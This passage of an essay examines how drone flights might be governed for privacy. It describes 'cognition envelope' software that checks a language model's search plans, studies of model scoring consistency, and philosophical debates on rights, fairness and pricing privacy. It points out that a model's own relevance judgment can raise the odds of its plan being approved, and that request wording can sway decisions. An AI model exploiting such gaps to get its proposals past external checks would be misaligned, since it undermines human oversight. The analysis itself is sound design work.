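*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes separate checks on a language model that helps a drone search for missing people. When the drone spots an object such as a mitten, the model describes it, judges whether it belongs to the missing person, proposes areas to search and decides who should carry out the search. The "cognition envelope", software outside the model, accepts the proposal, rejects it or alerts a person.

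One check concerns time and battery power. The other estimates how likely the person is to be in each area, by multiplying two weights for each cell of a map. The first depends on whether the person could have walked there in the time available, and the second on how strongly paths, shorelines and other features attract people like them. The software then compares the proposed area with the best one:

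*ρ = score of the proposed area / score of the best area*

The software accepts a proposal if its *ρ* and its position in the ranking of all areas are both high enough. If the proposal fails this test but reaches a lower threshold on either measure, an operator reviews it. The thresholds become less strict as the probabilities become more even. Suppose the required *ρ* is 0.8 when the person is certain to be in one particular area and 0.4 when every area is equally likely. A quarter of the way from certainty to complete uncertainty, the required *ρ* is 0.7, and three-quarters of the way it is 0.5. A proposal with a *ρ* of 0.6 is too low at the quarter point but high enough on this measure at the three-quarter point.

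Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the system on ten written missions, half of them adapted from real searches, with different clues, weather and search times. The language model judged the relevance of the clues correctly in 57 of 60 cases. The envelope's decisions on the resulting search plans were:

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person was likely to be | 53% | 43% | 5% |
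| Farther away | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures measure how often the envelope intervened, but not how often it was right to intervene. They also come from a version that ignored the clue when estimating where the person was. When the estimate included the clue, the envelope accepted more plans in both groups. That is sensible if the mitten belongs to the missing child, but the language model itself decided that the mitten was relevant. A wrong decision would raise the estimated probability around the mitten, making the envelope more likely to approve the model's own plan.

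Neither check covers privacy. A search of a campsite full of strangers would pass if the missing person was likely to be there and the battery was full. Designers could add a third check, such as a limit on person-hours of filming, but they shouldn't copy the existing thresholds, which relax under uncertainty. That makes sense when no search area is clearly best, but a privacy limit that relaxed the same way would give the drone more freedom when the software had less information about who was below.

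### Consistency and scores

The extra instructions in Goel and Gurevych's test changed what the models disclosed by 33 to 36 percentage points on average. Some of that change is desirable, since the instructions told the models to think about privacy. But how well an agent protects privacy then depends heavily on a few sentences that an operator can edit. It would take a different experiment to test whether a model gives the same answer when the same flight is described in different words.

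The nearest evidence comes from other fields. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared language models with experts who assess disability. Changing how a case was presented had little effect on either group's decisions, but their ratings of how well a person functioned were unrelated to how often they granted benefits. If the same is true of privacy, a model could refuse a flight it rated 2 for severity and allow one it rated 4. The models also scored higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but humility was unrelated to consistency in decisions.

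Repeating the same question gives more reassuring results. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had four language models rate the safety of conversations with chatbots. Agreement between five runs of the same model was 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the four models was 0.78. A city that switched to another supplier's model could therefore see some ratings change even though its rules stayed the same. A model's ratings could also be consistent but wrong. When a model's rating differed from the clinicians', the most common pattern was that the clinicians rated the conversation as best practice and the model rated it as having a high potential for harm.

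Severity scores are harder to validate. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts judged whether each dialogue was harmful. When a score of 2 or more counted as harmful, agreement between the model and the experts was 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39 because much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The comparison only separates scores of 1 from scores of 2 or more, so it doesn't test whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5 or whether the scores have the equal units that multiplication needs.

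Models may also score risks too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models scored the risk in 18 questions about computer security. Their scores rose and fell with those of human experts but were lower, especially compared with those of senior staff and specialists. In the version of the manhunt with a poorly tested drone, underestimating the expected violation by just 10% would lower the score from 5.3 to 4.77 and allow the police to fly. A designer could correct a consistent bias by comparing the model's scores with those of experts, but experts on drone privacy don't have an agreed scale either.

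### Judgement or formula

A language model's main advantage is that it can use facts nobody thought to list. It could treat a month of daily patrols differently from a search for a murderer. It could also take into account that the request mentions no warrant, or that residents have asked the police to come. A formula would need a new factor for each of these, with a scale and a rule for combining it with the other ten.

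The formula's advantage is that people can find its faults. Faults such as the product of sums are visible in its arithmetic, and a resident who disputes a score can recalculate the result. A language model also gives reasons, which may be easier for the resident to understand. But the disability study suggests that a model's stated rating may have little to do with its decision, so refuting the stated reason wouldn't necessarily change the decision.

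Formulas have less of an advantage in repeatability than they seem to, because two officials may enter different scores into the same formula, while a language model may give nearly the same rating five times in a row. But an official's score is a single recorded choice that an auditor can question. With a language model, the equivalent choice may lie in the wording of the request. Describing a patrol as "an active search for violent offenders", for example, could affect the answer even if every number in the request is correct.

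Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but says rules work better when errors are serious enough to require predictability, when individual judgement may not be reliable, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate that judgement. A police drone arguably meets all three conditions. The department that wants to fly the drone also writes the description given to the model, and the people below the drone don't take part in the conversation.

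This favours using a language model to find relevant facts and fixed software to enforce limits. For the manhunt, the model could check whether the request mentions a warrant, list the building's residents and suggest ways to film fewer of them. Separate software could then calculate the person-hours and block any flight over the cap, whatever reasons the model gave. The warrant check should also rely on the court's record, because a language model that reads only the request cannot tell whether the warrant exists.

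## Whether privacy may be traded against benefit at all

A cap on person-hours limits how much the police may film, but anyone who sets one still assumes that a good enough reason justifies some filming. Some critics reject this assumption because they think privacy and benefit can't be measured on one scale, while others think certain flights would be wrong even if they could.

### When neither flight is better

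Suppose the police can look for the murder suspect in two ways. One drone would scan 60 flats with an infrared camera and find him within minutes. Another would hover over the street doors with an ordinary camera until he came out. It would not look into anyone's home, but finding him would take about six hours longer, and he might hurt someone in that time. The official who has to choose can't say that either flight is better overall.

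That might mean that the two flights are equally good. A small change to one of them tests this:

1. Neither the 60-flat scan nor the door watch is better overall.
2. A scan of 59 flats that works just as well is better than a scan of 60.
3. The 59-flat scan is still not better than the door watch.
4. The 60-flat scan and the door watch are therefore not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.
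5. So the 60-flat scan is neither better than the door watch, nor worse, nor equally good.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls this the small improvement argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had used the same test in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. His example was a person who could be equally successful as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Chang uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, for things that no common unit can measure.

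A governor that gives each flight one score can't represent the official's judgements. If neither the 60-flat scan nor the door watch is better, their scores must be equal, so any flight that scores higher than the scan also scores higher than the door watch. Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that even ordinal numbers can't represent such judgements, so replacing ratio scales with rankings would not help.

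The official may lack information, in which case better measurement would settle the matter. Chang answers this objection with cases where the person choosing is the authority on the facts. A patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache may find neither less painful, and shortening the headache by a day may not change that. A resident might be unable to rank one scan of her bathroom against a year with a camera at the end of her street, and a survey could only record that she can't.

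#### Comparing without a common unit

Values can be compared without a common unit. Chang observes that a lifetime achievement plainly adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both. Similarly, scanning 60 flats to find a murderer is easier to justify than scanning them to find a stolen bicycle. For harder cases, Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options can be "on a par", meaning roughly that they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value.

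A designer can imitate this with a range of exchange rates. Suppose reasonable people may consider scanning one flat as bad as anything from 1 to 30 minutes' delay in catching the murderer. The 60-flat scan is then as bad as 60 to 1,800 minutes of delay, while the door watch takes 360 minutes longer, so neither is better at every rate. The 59-flat scan is better than the 60-flat scan at every rate, but better than the door watch only at some. These results match all three of the official's judgements. They also fit an account of parity suggested by the philosopher Joshua Gert and discussed in *Value Relations* (2008), on which two options are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either.

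Halving the scan to 30 flats would still not settle the choice, because at the highest rate, scanning 30 flats is as bad as 900 minutes of delay. Grant (2014) argues similarly in *Judging Without Scales* that judges may reasonably decide either way even after one option improves greatly.

The software has to compare the flights at each rate separately. If it stored only a range for each flight, the ranges would be 59 to 1,770 for the smaller scan and 60 to 1,800 for the larger one. These overlap almost completely, so they wouldn't show that the smaller scan is better. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that intervals of value can't represent parity.

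Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. One argument for parity would start with a scan of 400 flats, which is worse than the door watch at every rate, and remove one flat at a time. If removing a single flat never makes two comparable options incomparable, the 60-flat scan must also be comparable with the door watch. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that arguments of this form resemble the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to destroy the heap. Reiff, in *Incommensurability and moral value*, thinks we are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on the conception of morality we want. If Reiff is right, the test reveals the official's moral outlook rather than a fact about the flights.

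Someone still has to choose when reason doesn't settle the matter, and Raz thought that person may then go by what she wants. Chang objects that if her wants were relevant, she has already counted them, and if they weren't, bringing them in changes the question. Raz's answer suits the police even less, because an official's wish to fly the drone gives the residents no reason to accept the scan.

The small improvement argument therefore counts against giving every flight a single score, and against automatic verdicts when reasonable exchange rates rank the options differently. Software could still reject a scan that is worse at every reasonable rate and pass the unsettled cases to a person. It shouldn't settle them by tossing a coin, because that is appropriate only when flights are equally good. Chang thinks people can commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par, and a city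 might do so by deciding never to scan homes.

### Rights and small probabilities

A range of exchange rates still lets a large enough benefit outweigh anyone's privacy. Robert Nozick rejected such trades in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he treated rights as "side constraints". Applied to drones, the argument runs:

1. A resident has a right not to be watched inside her home.
2. A right limits what others may do in pursuit of their aims. It is not one more item in the total of good and bad results.
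3. Benefits to other people therefore can't justify violating the right, however many people benefit.
4. So the police may not scan an innocent resident's home to find a murderer.

The third step is easiest to accept when each benefit is small. Suppose a website secretly films a woman in her bathroom for a million viewers. Even if the filming is certain to wrong her and has a severity of 12, the value model's maximum, the expected violation is only 12. If each viewer's pleasure counts as 0.001, the total benefit is 1,000, which outweighs the violation.

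Kelman gives a harder case in his 1981 critique, *Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Police who can't catch any thieves frame an innocent man to deter them, and nobody ever finds out. If the prevented thefts would have caused more suffering than his imprisonment, a calculation of total suffering favours framing him.

Nozick's constraints also forbid violating one person's rights to prevent several violations by somebody else. This makes them stricter than a monthly cap of 2,000 person-hours, which permits violations until the cap is reached. It also makes them hard to accept in the manhunt, since few people would refuse to heat-scan one flat if that meant letting a murderer kill again.

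A common reply, threshold deontology, holds that ordinary benefits don't justify overriding a right, but large enough ones do. If scanning a home has a severity of 3, a benefit of 3.1 passes the value model's test. A threshold of 50 would instead forbid the scan for a benefit of 49 and allow it for 51. Such different treatment of 49 and 51 is hard to justify, and the total benefit to the website's million viewers would still be far above the threshold. A designer could exclude that benefit by counting only benefits about as serious as the intrusion, such as saving a life.

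Kelman doesn't regard rights as absolute either. He thinks a right holds unless it conflicts with another right or duty, in which case somebody has to deliberate. DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a collection of replies to Kelman, objects that this deliberation can't avoid quantities. Cleaner air might save one asthmatic from having to leave town but eliminate 1,000 jobs, or save 1,000 asthmatics but eliminate one job. These choices are morally different, and deciding that air matters more than jobs would not distinguish them. Ranking privacy above safety would likewise not help a city distinguish between scanning one flat and scanning 1,000.

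#### The chance of a violation

Most drone flights only risk violating a right. Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation. If any probability counts, no drone with a camera may fly over a town. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the same reasoning would ban driving, because every driver slightly increases other people's risk of death.

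The obvious fix is to ignore probabilities below a limit, such as 1 in 1,000. Nozick saw that this is difficult for the tradition he was discussing, which sets no minimum for harm because it holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson concludes that a limit on probability would have to come from outside a theory of rights.

The effect of the limit also depends on whether the designer applies it to one flight or many, and to one resident or everyone in view. If each flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of filming a particular resident at home, 1,000 independent flights have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. An average police flight in Chula Vista may have 4,700 residents in view. If each of them has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being filmed at home, such a flight would film 4.7 of them on average.

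A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right against a risk should depend on their attitude to risk, as a proxy for how much they value what the right protects. This might help two neighbours who know each other, but a drone can't determine the attitudes of 4,700 strangers. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder judges that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have so far produced only philosophical sketches.

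These difficulties matter less in the manhunt, because the camera is almost certain to scan innocent people's homes and the police intend it to. The objection from rights is therefore strongest against flights that look into homes on purpose, and weaker against a delivery drone that might film someone in a garden. It supports banning particular uses, perhaps with an exception for emergencies, but does not justify abandoning scoring for all flights.

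Weighing privacy against benefit can also lead to a categorical ban. Jansen (2015), in *The Ethics of Domestic Drones*, used proportional balancing among other methods and found the civil use of surveillance-capable drones largely justified in principle, but judged "biomimetic" spy drones, which imitate living things, categorically unethical.

### Who loses and who gains

A flight can be unfair to the people below it even if it violates no right. For example, a delivery might be worth $3 to a customer and cost each of ten neighbours 20 cents' worth of privacy. The total is $3 − $2 = $1, so the flight passes a cost-benefit test. The objection has four steps:

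1. The neighbours bear the loss of privacy, and they did not choose the flight.
2. The customer gets the benefit.
3. A gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another.
4. A positive total therefore doesn't justify the flight to the neighbours.

The third step is central to Hansson's criticism of conventional risk analysis, which adds up benefits and risks without regard to who has them. In his main example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak, but would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes and 10 if the gas is released, so minimising the total means sending him. Hansson thinks that a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. A city that kept all its drones over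 one housing estate to spare everyone else would treat the estate's residents similarly.

Requiring everyone's permission is impractical. Even if each of 4,700 residents had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a flight, independently of the others, the chance of all of them agreeing would be under 1%. Hansson notes that if everyone had a veto over the risks that others impose, we could all block one another.

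Philosophers therefore often consider what people would agree to under fair conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they will have. West and Bowman (2016), in *The Domestic Use of Drones*, think that few people behind the veil would approve of indiscriminate surveillance. More would probably approve of the manhunt, since anyone could be the murderer's next victim. But Hansson objects that people behind the veil need not all treat risk the same way. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome could disagree with someone who considers the average outcome about a patrol that makes a serious assault slightly less likely.

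#### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson looks for a rule that respects each person without making ordinary life impossible, and reaches it in five steps. Three neighbours of a delivery customer illustrate how the rules differ. Ann also has parcels delivered by drone. Beth doesn't, but she benefits from ambulance drones that film other people. Carol lives under the busiest route and gains only slightly more from all the city's drones together than she loses from them.

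| The flight may expose a neighbour to a risk if: | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. its benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2. its benefit to her outweighs the risk | refused | refused | refused |
| 3. as 2, or several people share the same risk and the arrangement benefits her more than it costs her | allowed | refused | refused |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | allowed | allowed | allowed |
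| 5. as 4, and the system is fair to her | allowed | allowed | refused |

The value model uses the first rule. The second is close to the standard for clinical trials, where the benefits to each participant should outweigh the risks to that participant, but it would ground almost every drone. Hansson chooses the fifth but calls it preliminary. He doesn't define a fair share, so a city would have to decide how many flights over Carol's home are too many.

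Another reply is to compensate the people affected. In the delivery example, the customer could pay each neighbour 20 cents and still be $1 better off. But a standard cost-benefit test requires only that the customer *could* pay, so the neighbours may receive nothing. Payment also doesn't always amount to permission. A stranger who films someone through a bedroom window doesn't gain the right to do so by leaving $100 on the doorstep.

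A vote or a warrant can partly replace the consent that nobody could collect. West and Bowman recommend laws that cover warrants, data retention and the reporting of drone use, and want officials to consider the views of the people under surveillance. A vote may still be unfair to a minority. If 30% of voters live under the drone routes, the other 70% can outvote them. A warrant is fairer because the police must justify the particular search to a judge who gains nothing from it.

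The economist Robert Solow, replying to Kelman, points out that textbooks on cost-benefit analysis already allow a judgement about distribution to override the total. If he is right, this objection rules out only decisions based on the total alone. A city could record gains and losses separately for each neighbourhood and stop a programme that leaves any of them worse off. A governor that checks flights one at a time couldn't do this.

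### Pricing privacy

Payment raises another worry, which is that privacy may be the wrong kind of thing to price. The argument is:

1. People value some things, such as friendship, differently from the goods they buy and sell.
2. A price treats a thing as exchangeable for anything else that costs the same.
3. Pricing something of the first kind therefore misrepresents it, and may make people value it less.
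4. Privacy is of the first kind, so nobody should price it.

Chang names Elizabeth Anderson among the philosophers who think some goods have a special status and don't belong on the same scale as commodities. She remarks that if one unit measured everything, the loss of a child might equal the loss of twenty beach holidays.

Kelman adds that putting a price on something can lower its value, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. People who declare that something is not for sale show that they value it for its own sake, and they settle the matter once. Putting a price on it encourages them to reconsider repeatedly. The value model similarly reopens the question of residents' privacy before every flight.

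DeLong replies that cost affects even the things people treasure. Someone may love their family and still phone less often when long-distance calls are expensive. Kelman supports his claim with everyday examples, such as the low worth of paid-for praise, rather than measurements. His evidence is also about money, and a severity score of 9 in a drone's software is less likely to change how people think about their homes, since most of them will never see the score.

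Kelman's distinction between private and public choices is a better argument against borrowed prices. People take risks with their own lives and may still want the government to protect life more strictly than they do. A woman who gives an app her location for a discount may vote against police drones that record it. Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, reply that somebody still has to find out what trade-off citizens want, and that any objective way to do so would be part of cost-benefit analysis.

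#### A loss nobody's price includes

Privacy is also partly a public good, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. People who never join a protest benefit from living in a city where others can, so they too are harmed when drones discourage protest. West and Bowman warn that drones may change the character of civic culture.

Adding up individual losses can badly underestimate such a change. Imagine 100 people who would each join a demonstration only if enough others had already joined. The first needs nobody, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on, so all 100 take part. If a police drone frightens off the second person, the third sees only one demonstrator and stays at home, and so does everyone after that. The drone directly deters one person, but attendance falls from 100 to 1. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a chain like this in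 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently.

Real crowds are rarely so fragile, but a survey that asked each person what they would lose from the drone's presence would miss the effect on the others. Solow agrees with Kelman that the sum of what individuals would privately sacrifice may misstate what the public would sacrifice, though he calls this at worst an error of technique. A model could include demonstrations as a separate term, but its designer would then have to know how each person's decision depends on everyone else's, which is much harder to measure than the distance to the nearest home.

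#### The value behind a refusal

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis argue that refusing to price something, such as privacy, still implies a value for it, but one that nobody can inspect. Kelman himself states the argument that regulators who spend $1 billion to save 100 lives in effect value a life at $10 million or more, whether or not they say so.

A city that rejects a drone patrol that would have saved $96,000 and exposed residents to 480,000 person-hours of filming implicitly values a person-hour of privacy at 20 cents or more. If the same city approves traffic flights that each save $100 and cause 2,000 person-hours of filming, it implicitly values a person-hour at 5 cents or less. By cancelling 48 traffic flights and allowing 5% of the patrol, it could save the same amount of money with 72,000 fewer person-hours of filming (48 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 480,000). Butters, Calfee and Ippolito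 make this argument about safety rules, where inconsistent values can lead to more deaths.

The city might answer that an hour of filming outside somebody's home is worse than an hour on a main road. That is a good reason to treat the flights differently, and residents can dispute it once the city has given it. Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, also thinks the method can serve people who are suspicious of it. She argues that the formal, economic and ethical objections don't undermine its value to environmentalists.

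Kelman replies that the implied number plays no part in a deliberate judgement. The official thinks about the case and decides, and someone else works out the number afterwards. This is a fair description of how people decide, but the number can still expose an inconsistency like the city's. *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Lohmann, 1997) raises the more practical concern that the analysis can shift accountability onto supposedly impersonal mechanisms. An official who says the calculation approved a flight may be harder to hold responsible than one who says "I approved it".

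The objection to pricing therefore rules out careless numbers, such as using a customer's price for an app as the value of everyone's privacy, but it still allows the city to publish a trade-off it is making anyway.

An ethical governor lets a calculation make the decision, which neither Kelman nor his opponents defend. DeLong says that no sensible analyst is bound by the numbers. Butters, Calfee and Ippolito know of no advocate who wants staff economists to reduce everything to dollars and report only the total.
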